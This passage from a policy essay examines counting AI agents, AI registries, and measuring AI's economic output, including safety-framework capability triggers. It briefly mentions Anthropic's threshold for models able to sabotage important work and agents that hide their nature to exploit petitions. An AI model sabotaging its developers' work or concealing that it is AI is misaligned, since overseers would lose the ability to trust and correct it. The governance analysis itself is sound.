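Researchers have had more success listing products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, started with 95 candidates and kept 30. A product had to be able to pursue complex goals with little supervision, be open to the public and have some claim to importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. The index excluded systems that companies use only internally, so Anthropic's 30,000 agents would not appear. Another list, AIAgentsList.com, has more than 600 entries. Nearly all of the 30 products in the index run on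 three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The index can therefore support a count of 30 products or about three model families, but neither number shows how many agents are in use.

The index records 45 facts about each product, including who makes it and whether it identifies itself as AI. Staufer and colleagues used public information and correspondence with developers, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries. By default, most of the products don't disclose to users or third parties that they are AI, so anyone counting agents by their online activity would miss many of them.

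Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, made the most ambitious attempt at a total, projecting the number of "digital minds" up to 2050. He uses the term for AI systems with visible traits that make them candidates for moral concern, whether or not they have any experiences. The five traits are stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and general intelligence. A system need not have them all. Some of his analyses score each trait from 1 to 3, add the scores, square the total and divide by 225, the highest possible result. A system with a total of 10 then counts as 44% minded and one with a total of 7 as 22%.

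Shiller considered several things to measure, including the amount of computation. Measuring computation avoids the question of where one system ends and the next begins, but it requires good data on how heavily companies use their chips, and a given amount is hard to interpret. He chose to count the roles that systems fill for people. Under this rule, a hundred virtual friends that share one model and one group of chips count as a hundred systems.

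His first method lists the uses people might have for digital minds, such as companions, secretaries and game characters, and estimates how many people will adopt each. His second projects how many AI chips there will be and how efficient they will become, assumes that some share of them runs digital minds, and calculates how many minds they could support. Together the methods suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050. The overall range runs from millions to tens of billions.

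Shiller calls the exercise speculative and says that a 95% confidence interval would span several orders of magnitude, but his results are still useful for understanding the causes of growth. In the middle of his range, most systems are consumer products, and their number depends on how many human customers there are. The very high totals come from unlikely scenarios with many simulated people and replacements for office workers, which do not each need a human customer. The count could also be much lower if customers prefer software without a personality, because a company could then do the same work with far fewer systems that qualify as minds.

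### Proposals to count AI or register it

Chopra (2025) makes the most literal proposal for a census in *The Invisible Economy*, from the MIT Media Lab. He argues that governments will soon have to manage billions of agents and have no system for measuring them. His "agentic census" would identify agents, catalogue what they can do and monitor which human skills they use. Researchers would combine this data with the simulations of the human population that they already build from ordinary census records. A state could then test, for example, how a loss of programming jobs might spread to restaurants and childcare.

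Chopra notes that the ordinary census counts 50,000 software engineers in North Carolina, but nobody knows how many coding agents work alongside them. His demonstration estimated how much work agents could affect in each of the 50 states, and in North Carolina it found potential pressure on $12.8 billion of economic activity and 116,000 workers. Those figures measure the exposure of human jobs, not the number of agents. Counting agents would still require a unit, and Chopra points out that a census of people works because people have addresses.

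He also argues that, without a public system, only the companies that build agents will see how those agents are changing society. He leads the project that would provide such a system, but the point holds regardless of his interest, because AI companies already have records of their sessions. A government that declined to count agents would therefore know less than the companies, just as it would if it declined to test capability.

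Identifiers could do the job of an address. Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and her co-authors proposed a scheme that came out of a workshop in August 2026. An agent would get an identifier from an independent registry, which would tie it to a responsible person or company. Like a licence plate, the identifier would reveal little by itself, but someone the agent had harmed could ask the registry to trace the owner. Businesses could ignore it for small transactions and demand more before letting an agent open a bank account or rent AI chips. Because agents can be copied, the registry would have to record which agent came from which and what each may do.

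The workshop's main purpose was accountability, and a total would be a by-product. It would also be incomplete, because the scheme could start without any new law and criminals would have little reason to join.

American legislators have proposed a simpler unit. On 21 July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or AI AGENT Act, which would require large online platforms to let AI agents act on users' behalf. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the bill creates a registry "for trusted AI agents" at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. But the June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), registers providers, meaning anyone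 who operates or offers at least one agent. A company with ten million agents and a person who runs one at home would each have one entry in the registry.

The draft also avoids counting agents in other provisions. Platforms could charge for heavy use based on the volume of requests, and an agent would have no greater right of access than its user. The Federal Trade Commission would treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced bill also describes registration of providers. The bill was awaiting action in the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote.

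New York has opened a portal where large developers of advanced AI must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The register lists developers, not AI agents, and will probably be short because the law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* promised identities that would let a person or company give an agent limited powers, such as permission to view data or make payments up to a set amount. The plan that followed was much narrower. In ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, says that agents will get no identity of their own. Instead, people will be able to register an extra code for themselves that marks actions software takes on their behalf. Registration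 will be voluntary, companies cannot take part at first, and each person may register one agent.

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, called the bill dangerous in its current form, saying that registration is of little use unless agents also get a login as secure as a national identity card. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet still approved a bill on 12 November. Because of the limit of one agent per person, the register can never list more agents than there are Estonians, however many agents they use.

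China comes closest to numbering the agents themselves. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* lists seven national standards on how agents connect to one another, two of which cover identity codes and identity management. The standards authority plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot projects. The newsletter Geopolitechs reports that a Chinese policy document discusses research on platforms for registering agents. If the pilots succeed, officials could know how many codes exist, but the total would depend on whether a sub-agent needs its own.

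### The argument from copying

Births and emigration took about four decades to turn Lebanon's Christian majority into a minority. Software can multiply much faster. In their joint work on digital minds, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman raise the problem this creates for democracy. If each AI system had a vote or a claim to resources on the same terms as a person, whoever could copy AI systems could outnumber everyone else.

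If a country with 10 million voters gave a vote to every running agent, someone could start with one agent and double the number every hour. After 24 hours there would be almost 17 million agents, holding 63% of the votes. The copies would have the same training and starting memories, so they would probably vote alike, and their owner might be able to tell them how to vote. The same problem would arise with a public fund that paid an equal amount to each member of the population, if agents counted as members.

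People can also inflate a count, as the Bosnian campaign to register absent relatives did. But the number of emigrants limited that campaign, and inspectors could check whether the people registered lived in Bosnia. With AI, an inspection would find the millions of extra systems actually running.

The supply of chips also limits the number of agents, and 17 million capable ones would need a great many chips. This objection is weaker than it may seem, because Shiller expects that computing power will seldom be the main limit on the number of digital minds. An owner could also run more copies on the same chips, each more slowly, which would increase the number of agents but not the work done. Giving each family of copies a single vote would stop owners from gaining votes this way, but officials would need to know which agents descended from which.

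The argument is a strong reason never to allocate votes or money by the number of AI systems, but it is not a reason to avoid counting them. India published four censuses while still allocating parliamentary seats by the 1971 figures, and a government could likewise publish a yearly estimate of running agents without using it in any formula. Lebanon's leaders had a harder choice, because the National Pact rested on the idea that seats should reflect the size of each community. A state that has never promised AI systems a share in proportion to their numbers does not face that problem.

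Because AI systems can be copied, governments also have a reason to identify them. Many human institutions assume that each account or signature comes from one person, and agents that don't disclose what they are can exploit this in public consultations or online petitions. Officials could protect these channels without counting agents by making participants prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues warn that having to prove this repeatedly would create friction for people. Identifiers for agents would shift some of that burden to the people who run the agents, but only if those people comply.

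### Whether a count would support a claim to representation

Someone who accepts all this might still worry that counting AI systems in a census would suggest they are a population with claims of its own. Small groups in Kenya want a place on the census list because being listed helps them to be heard. Chopra calls agents half of a "hybrid" population about which statisticians know nothing. If an official agency adopted that language, advocates for AI rights could cite it.

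A more practical danger is that counting a group can give power to others even when the group has none. The US census counts children and foreign residents, who cannot vote in federal elections but still add to their state's share of House seats. Until after the Civil War, the Constitution also counted three fifths of enslaved people, which gave extra seats to the states that enslaved them. If a legislature added AI systems to the population total, a state with many data centres would gain seats without any of those systems voting. Keeping AI figures out of the population total would prevent this, and so would laws that reserve representation for humans.

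The usual reply is that governments register cars, ships and dogs without anyone concluding that they deserve political representation. The purpose of registering tools is to let officials find the owner. Vahtras makes the same point about Estonia's codes, and the licence-plate comparison depends on it.

The reply is right that a headcount can't show whether AI systems have interests. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sebo, who directs a programme on minds and ethics at New York University, bases rights on sentience and interests. Living in a community and having a stake in it adds political rights, such as having one's interests represented. On this view, 50,000 agents without interests would have no claim to representation, while a single agent with interests might have one.

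But some registers would help advocates more than others. Sebo's conditions for political rights presuppose a being that persists and belongs somewhere. A registry that followed each agent for years and recorded its ancestry and permissions would document much of that. Hadfield and colleagues discuss legal personhood as something governments might consider once they can identify agents reliably, but they doubt that accountability requires it and warn that owners could use it to escape liability. A total of sessions or computing power would help much less, because it doesn't identify any individual that could hold a right.

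Refusing to count AI systems would not settle whether they matter morally. Sebo thinks that people who fear being outweighed by very large nonhuman populations have a motive to look for theories that avoid that conclusion, and that economic dependence on AI will strengthen the incentive to ignore the question. If some AI systems turned out to have interests, a government that had not counted them would not know how many were affected.

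Rodriguez asks in the same interview whether a system made in the United States and then copied to China would become a Chinese citizen. Officials keeping a register of individual agents might eventually have to settle that question, but they could avoid it by registering owners, who already have a nationality.

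## Measuring how much of production AI accounts for

A count of AI agents would give little idea of how much work they do, since a thousand agents running a country's ports could do more than a million answering trivia questions. Governments measure economic output through gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. But the United States, home to most of the largest AI developers, has no official figure for how much of its GDP comes from AI.

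### How AI enters the national accounts

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up what final buyers spend, the value each firm adds (its sales minus what it buys from other firms), or the incomes that people and companies earn from production. The three methods should give the same total, and each includes AI's contribution under other names.

Three economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, use invented transactions to show how the national accounts record AI (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025, *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*). In the first, a telecommunications company pays $100 for customer service software that uses AI. This adds $100 to GDP as investment in software, and the accounts don't distinguish it from software without AI. In another, a design firm pays $25 to use an AI code generator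 for three months and sells the resulting software for $100. GDP rises by $100, because the $25 is an intermediate input, something a firm uses up while making its own product.

In GDP, chips count as investment when a data centre buys them. If the chips are imported, their value is also subtracted, so a company that buys $1 million of Taiwanese chips adds nothing to American GDP at that stage. Research on new algorithms counts as investment in research and development. A household's AI subscription counts as consumer spending, but a free chatbot involves no payment to record.

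The tables behind American GDP have thousands of product categories, including three for different types of powered saw blade, but none only for AI. Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, report that no line item identifies AI's economic impact. In September 2025, BEA (2025) announced new data on business investment in data centres. These figures help, but data centres also run ordinary websites, and the cost of building one does not show what the AI inside it produces.

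When an activity spans several industries, BEA can build a *satellite account*, a supplementary set of figures that follows the same methods as GDP but groups economic activity differently. In BEA's satellite account, the digital economy made up 10.0 percent of GDP in 2022. To build one for AI, statisticians would have to decide which products count, estimate how much of each product category is AI, and then trace the output to industries.

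### What "AI's share" could mean

Someone who asks about AI's share of the economy could have any of three quantities in mind.

*Spending on AI as a share of GDP* is the easiest measure to estimate, but the result depends on which spending is included. Adding the price of chips to the price of the services they produce would count some of the same value twice.

*Quality-adjusted AI output* is the amount of work AI systems produce, adjusted for improvements in the systems. A better answer counts as more output even if it costs the customer less than last year's. Because quality-adjusted output has no natural unit, economists usually report its growth rate.

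The *AI share of production* is the part of an economy's output attributed to AI systems rather than to human labour or other capital. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI replaces them, proposes measuring it "as a distinct category from either labor or capital". Economists normally divide income between workers and the owners of capital, and American workers have received around 60 percent for most of the past century. Income from AI would count as capital income, along with income from buildings and patents. If the workers' share fell, the usual figures would not show whether income from AI or from something else had replaced it.

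Kulveit and colleagues offer no formula, and the code generator example shows why one is hard to write. The AI company pays $20 of its $25 fee to its own staff and keeps $5. The design firm pays $55 in wages and keeps $20. Spending on AI is $25 out of $100, but the output attributable to AI might be only the $5 the AI company keeps, or as much as $45 if it includes the whole fee and the design firm's surplus. The BEA economists point out that any productivity gain from the generator would show up in that surplus, where nobody could separate it from other profits. Rules that tie taxes or payments to AI's share would need an agreed way to measure it.

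### An estimate of $250 billion

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure the American AI economy. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. They used projections of AI data centres' electricity consumption and data on the types of chip in use to calculate how many hours each type ran, then multiplied the hours by the chip's rental price.

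A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year can power 100,000 chips if each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs one kilowatt. Running all 8,760 hours of the year, those chips supply 876 million chip-hours, worth about $1.75 billion at $2 an hour. By this method, American spending on AI computing rose from $36.9 billion in 2023 to $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimated spending from global chip sales, and found that the two methods agreed once they allowed for the difference in coverage.

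To get from computing to "AI GDP", they imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island that buys its electricity and human labour from the mainland. The island's GDP is the value of what it produces minus what it buys. They assume that companies use half their computing for training and research, and half for *inference*, which means running finished models for users. Training counts as investment, worth $109.6 billion in 2025. For inference, they add a 50 percent markup to the cost of computing, giving $164.4 billion in revenue from AI services. Subtracting $11.9 billion for electricity and about $11.3 billion for human labour leaves $250.7 billion, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines.

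American GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025, so AI GDP was equivalent to roughly 0.8 percent of it. This is not a strict share, because official GDP does not record all of the same activity in the same way. AI GDP also covers only the AI sector, so if a law firm uses AI to do twice as much work, most of the extra value is counted in the rest of the economy.

Some of the assumptions have only a modest effect on the estimate. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide computing between training and inference, but the same method would give about $268 billion if inference took 70 percent and about $233 billion if it took 30 percent. The markup is also uncertain, because companies disclose little about their margins.

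### Why growth of 2,000 percent is not economic growth

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that quality-adjusted AI production grew by 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025. For inference, they used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models. The cheapest price per token (roughly a fragment of a word) at each level of benchmark performance fell by about 97 percent a year. Models also gave answers about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a given piece of work fell by about 94 percent, to a sixteenth of what it had been. Spending on inference rose about 2.4-fold, which at a sixteenth of the price implies that inference output rose about 39-fold.

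Training grew more slowly. Each year, the amount of computing roughly tripled and better algorithms made each unit almost three times as productive, so output rose nearly ninefold. Averaging the growth of inference and training gives the figure of more than 2,000 percent.

Suppose customers buy 1,000 AI answers at $1 each, and a year later they buy 20,000 at 10 cents each. The quantity has risen 20-fold, or by 1,900 percent, but spending has only doubled, from $1,000 to $2,000. In an economy of $100,000 that otherwise stayed the same, AI's share of spending would rise from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

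The 1,900 percent does not measure how much customers gain either, which is somewhere between $900 and $18,000, depending on how useful the extra answers are to them. They save $900 on the first 1,000 answers. The other 19,000 were worth less than $1 each to them, since they did not buy them at that price, and at least 10 cents each, since they bought them now.

The real figures are also uncertain because a higher benchmark score does not always make a model more useful at work, as Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge. They calculate that real GDP growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed into final products. They treat those numbers as an upper bound and do not claim that mismeasured AI has materially changed headline GDP so far. A review of their work, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, likewise argues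 that the growth rates describe productive capacity, and recommends publishing AI accounts with uncertainty ranges.

### Choosing a measure instead of refusing one

Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for the United States in 2025 give very different impressions of the same industry.

| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI GDP compared with US GDP | about 0.8% |
| Growth in spending on AI computing | 142% |
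| Growth in physical computing | 214% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted AI production | 2,271% |
| AI GDP at 2023 prices | $31.2 trillion |

The last figure is about the size of the American economy. It values AI services at what they would have cost in 2023, when nobody would have bought nearly that much.

A government could truthfully publish the 0.8 percent figure to make AI look unimportant, or publish the 2,271 percent figure to cause alarm. Much of the difference comes from the price adjustment, which few people would ever examine. According to Korinek and McKelvey, a price fall of 20 to 30 percent a year already counts as an outlier when statistical agencies adjust for quality. An agency could make AI's growth look far smaller without hiding any data by assuming that inference prices fell by 30 percent, which would lower its estimate of output growth in 2025 from more than 3,700 percent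 to about 250 percent.

Choosing a measure that shows a small AI share might not work for long. AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in nominal terms in 2025. If that pace continued and the whole economy grew by 5 percent a year, AI GDP would reach about 2 percent of GDP in 2026, 4 percent in 2027 and 10 percent in 2028. Shortages of chips and electricity could slow this growth well before then.

The history of computer chips gives some support to those who expect AI to stay small in the national accounts. Chips improved enormously for decades, but their share of GDP stayed modest because prices fell almost as fast as quality rose. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could be different because chips made workers more productive, so the gains depended on how much those workers could do, whereas AI may replace them. AI would then compete with human workers on price, and its price might stop falling so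 quickly. Their data end in 2025, before any such change, so they can't settle the question.

### Neglect and refusal

No statistical agency appears to have refused to produce an AI account because it feared the result. The obstacles officials describe are practical. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak say in *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP* that statisticians have yet to settle what the account should cover, including whether it should count data centre construction. Existing trade figures mix AI chips with other chips. Private data can be expensive, and new government surveys would take many years.

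Limited funding constrains what BEA can measure. BEA's *Discontinued or Delayed Statistics* lists the digital economy account, the closest existing model for an AI account, among the products affected by budget or resource limits. BEA announced the account's end in July 2024, and the latest estimates on its *Digital Economy* page are for 2022. The American Statistical Association notes that in 2025 BEA could not afford the tax data it normally uses to update GDP.

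The closest thing to a decision not to measure comes from Canada. Every five years, Canada, Mexico and the United States together revise the classes they use to group businesses by industry. Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) reports a call to review the class that includes data centres because of their growing role in AI. The agency postponed the review until the next revision, saying that research had barely begun and little time remained.

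Lebanon's leaders avoided a census because they expected to lose by it. Statistics Canada gave a technical reason and put the question on its research agenda, and BEA's economists publish papers on how an AI account could work. Officials lack a number either way, so the immediate effect may be the same. However, more money or a better survey can end neglect but not a refusal, which lasts until the people who fear the figure lose power or change their minds.

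It can be hard to tell the two apart when politicians control the budget. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, says $10 million more a year would let the bureau expand the sample for its monthly jobs survey and better detect changes in the labour market. Trump fired her in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, which he claimed without evidence was rigged. The dispute was not about AI, but it showed that a president may punish an agency for an unwelcome economic figure.

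### Official data on AI and work

The American government knows more about which firms use AI than about how much AI produces. Since 2023 the Census Bureau has surveyed businesses every two weeks about their use of AI, and it has sometimes asked similar questions in an annual survey. The results of such surveys vary widely with the wording. Economists at Northwestern University and American University found that the estimated effect of AI on employment could be negative or positive, depending on the method used to identify the jobs most exposed to AI.

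The monthly jobs report is little help because it has no category for technology and puts much of the industry under "information", alongside newspapers and film studios. Nathan Goldschlag, research director at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, argues that governments cannot make good policy without knowing what is happening. EIG (2026) makes eleven recommendations for better measurement. The Foundation for American Innovation, in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025), asked the Census Bureau to add basic questions about AI investment to its annual survey of businesses.

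In June 2026 a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill that would expand data collection and require a yearly federal report on how AI affects the workforce. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and one of its sponsors, said the government would make mistakes if it made big decisions about AI "in a vacuum." Because the bill concerns jobs, it would still leave the government without an estimate of AI's share of production.

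### The new international rules

Most countries compile GDP according to the System of National Accounts, an international standard. Its latest revision, the first in 17 years, is due for global adoption by 2030. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, note that the revision recognises the role of AI, but they expect the early stages of an economic transformation to be hard to see in current statistics. They say one difficulty is tracking inputs that cross borders, such as when a British company uses a model running in an American data centre.

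The revision also treats data as an asset, so a company's datasets will count as investment, as its buildings do. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is due to publish its first estimate of their value on 17 December 2026. The Business Times' *UK economy may actually be much bigger after statistics overhaul* reports that James Benford, a director general at the ONS, expects the estimate to be 2 to 4 percent of GDP. In an economy of £3.2 trillion, that is £64 billion to £128 billion. The estimate will cover data of all kinds, so it will not show AI's contribution separately.

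Such revisions can affect government decisions. In 2025 Britain's official budget forecaster lowered its productivity assumptions because ONS figures had shown weak growth for years, and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced £26 billion of tax rises to fill the projected gap. Later revisions showed that output per hour had grown by 1.3 percent a year between 2009 and 2019, almost double the earlier estimate of 0.7 percent.

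Benford fears that official data may understate AI's impact at first and overstate it later. Companies spend heavily on reorganising work and training staff before they benefit from AI, and the national accounts miss much of that investment. The later benefits then look larger than they are because the starting point was too low. The new treatment of data has a similar weakness, since statisticians can only value a company's own datasets by adding up what they cost to make. If staff once built a dataset for £1 million and AI can now build it for £200,000, it will enter the accounts at a fifth of its former value, even if it is just as useful.

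## Which human arrangements depend on these measurements

Declining to measure AI can protect a human institution only if a measurement could otherwise change it. Many institutions don't depend on such measurements. Election laws, for example, define who may vote regardless of any statistic about AI. Some newer rules take effect when an AI model or company passes a stated threshold, so they can fail if nobody measures whether it has. Wages, tax revenue and the power to strike depend on how much employers and governments need people, whether or not anyone measures AI.

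### Rights that the law reserves for people

Constitutions and election laws give votes and public offices to adult citizens. These are frozen shares too, but they were never based on relative numbers, as Lebanon's ratio was, so counting AI systems could not discredit them.

Several American states have also passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, which lets people and companies own property, make contracts and go to court in their own names. Idaho's 2022 statute denies it to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded a similar list from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising the personhood of AI, plants, bodies of water and astronomical objects, among other things. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and preventing them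 from owning property or serving as company directors.

None of these laws sets a test score at which the state must reconsider, so Idaho has no need to avoid measuring AI capability. A later legislature could repeal the state's statute by an ordinary majority, and an official report that AI systems reasoned better than people might help those who wanted repeal. But the serious arguments for AI rights, such as Sebo's, depend on whether the systems have interests, which no capability score can establish. A state that wanted to make repeal harder would do better to put the rule in its constitution than to stop testing.

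These laws protect only a *formal share*, the authority or resources that a party holds by law or agreement. This can differ from *actual influence*, which is what a party can bring about in practice. If AI agents made nearly all the decisions at a company and the human directors signed what the agents recommended, the company would still be a legal person. Kulveit and colleagues cite Leggett's observation that American corporations have a right to political speech and may fund political activity. The company could therefore spend money on an election in Idaho, on its agents' advice, without any AI system being a legal person there.

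### Rules that take effect at a threshold

A *trigger* is a rule that makes something happen once a measured quantity crosses a stated level. Income tax bands are an example. The best-known triggers for AI are in developers' voluntary safety frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI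 (2026) published a separate framework in May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the older one as its foundation.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 lists four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, a third concerns AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, and the fourth concerns the automation of research. Anthropic considers the fourth met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing and better algorithms, a year at double speed brings two years of progress, an 81-fold gain.

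Both companies rely on their own tests and judge the results themselves. If a government stopped measuring AI capability, these triggers would still apply, but the government would have no independent way to tell whether a company had applied them honestly.

Legislators have mostly chosen quantities that are easier to measure than capability. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold. Illinois' SB 315 sets a threshold of $500 million in company revenue. California's SB 53 combines the same revenue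 figure with a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

A government could enforce these rules while refusing to test any model, because developers know how much computing they use and accountants already add up revenue. But a fixed computing threshold becomes outdated. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. Two years after a model is trained exactly at the European threshold, a developer could match it with a ninth of the computing on the low estimate, or about 1/3,600 on the high one. The Commission can change the threshold, but if it doesn't, capable models will fall below it even though the official figures are accurate.

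*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. At the 2024 world output of roughly $110 trillion, payments would start once annual profits passed about $110 billion.

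In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of the $2.41 trillion between the first two thresholds and 20% of the $2.32 trillion above the second, or about $488 billion. The small payments in the lower band are partly meant to test the arrangement before much money depends on it.

The Windfall Clause depends on each company's profits relative to world output, not on AI's share of production. If AI systems produced half the world's output and earned profits equal to 5% of world output, 50 companies splitting those profits equally would each earn 0.1% and owe nothing. One company could also owe hundreds of billions of dollars even if nobody knew how much AI contributed to the economy. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted it to be easy to tell whether a company had met its obligations. They worried less about missing statistics than about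 loopholes and strategic accounting, which they accepted that careful drafting would only partly prevent.

### What happens when the number is missing

Every trigger needs a *default rule*, which sets what must happen when the measurement is missing or unclear. A drug company that never runs a clinical trial cannot sell its drug, because regulators treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse. A company can usually sell ordinary software unless somebody shows that the company has broken a law.

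Suppose testers put the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability at 20%. With the same threshold and test results, the developer can carry on if the rule applies only once testers have demonstrated the capability, but must add safeguards if it applies until they have ruled the capability out.

OpenAI has used the stricter default. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In August 2026, while testing of its unreleased model Astra was still under way, it wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this preliminary evidence as one reason for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating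 in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and began a limited release two days later. The default led to earlier safeguards, but OpenAI also decided which safeguards were sufficient, and uncertainty about the model did not delay its release for long.

Anthropic faced the same difficulty and handled it differently. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Under the policy, a model that crossed the threshold would have needed a documented case that Anthropic had dealt with such risks, and Anthropic did similar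 work without declaring that Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The previous version had committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, which could have meant pausing development. The new version dropped that pledge. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay development only when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A revision in April clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, but that freedom does not commit it to pausing.

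*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the rewrite qualified support. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also notes that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023, so other developers' reactions matter. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because admitting that a promise no longer holds doesn't compensate the people who acted on it.

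Anthropic could escape its old trigger by changing the rule, so it did not need to hide or avoid any measurement. Lebanon's deputies did much the same at Taif, where they replaced one ratio with another without counting the population. A party that controls a rule can therefore escape an inconvenient number even when everyone knows it. This limits how much official measurement can protect people and, where the rules are voluntary, how much harm official silence can do.

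### Whom a missing measurement helps

Lebanon's missing census helped the Maronites, whose share of the population was shrinking, because Muslims needed a new count, or at least an agreement about numbers, to claim more seats. Missing AI measurements would not protect people in the same way. AI companies can sign up customers and replace office workers without any official figure. The law mostly acts as a restraint on their growth, and if the figure that would trigger the restraint is missing, growth continues.

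Several proposals depend on these measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on revenue that AI generates, to redistribute income and subsidise human work in important sectors. Until officials agree how to measure that revenue, the owners keep the money. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would prohibit training above a certain amount of computing. To enforce it, governments would have to know where the chips are, and smuggled chips leave no formal records. A country that had never tracked its chips would struggle to stop a secret training project, and it could not prove to its rivals that it had none.

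Anthropic's remaining promise to delay works the same way. It requires clear evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition applies. The American testing centre's published comparisons of Chinese and American models are one source of such evidence. If governments stopped producing these comparisons, the condition would be harder to meet, and Anthropic would be freer to continue.

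The European rule is a clear exception, however, because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise. The extra duties would therefore apply even if nobody had measured the model's abilities. Below that threshold, they apply only if the model meets the legal test for high-impact capabilities in another way or the Commission designates it.

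Licensing can have an even stronger effect. A company that wants to carry passengers in driverless cars in California must submit safety evidence to get state permits. If the state refused to look at any evidence, no new company could start and human drivers would keep the work, because the law bars these services until someone has shown that they are safe.

AI companies can also lose business when governments stop publishing assessments. A favourable assessment reassures customers, and an unfavourable one of a foreign model sends business to its competitors. This loss is probably small compared with the restraints that missing figures let developers avoid, since large customers can run their own tests, but no study compares the two.

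The effect of a missing measurement depends largely on what the law requires by default. If officials must prove danger before they can act, a missing measurement favours the companies, but if companies must prove safety before they can proceed, it favours whoever is already doing the job. A government that hoped to preserve human arrangements by not measuring AI would first have to write the second requirement into its laws. Refusing to measure would then amount to a ban, and developers would have a strong reason to demand a test. Officials might find it easier to defend an open ban, with reasons, than a refusal to test.

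### Arrangements that depend on people being needed

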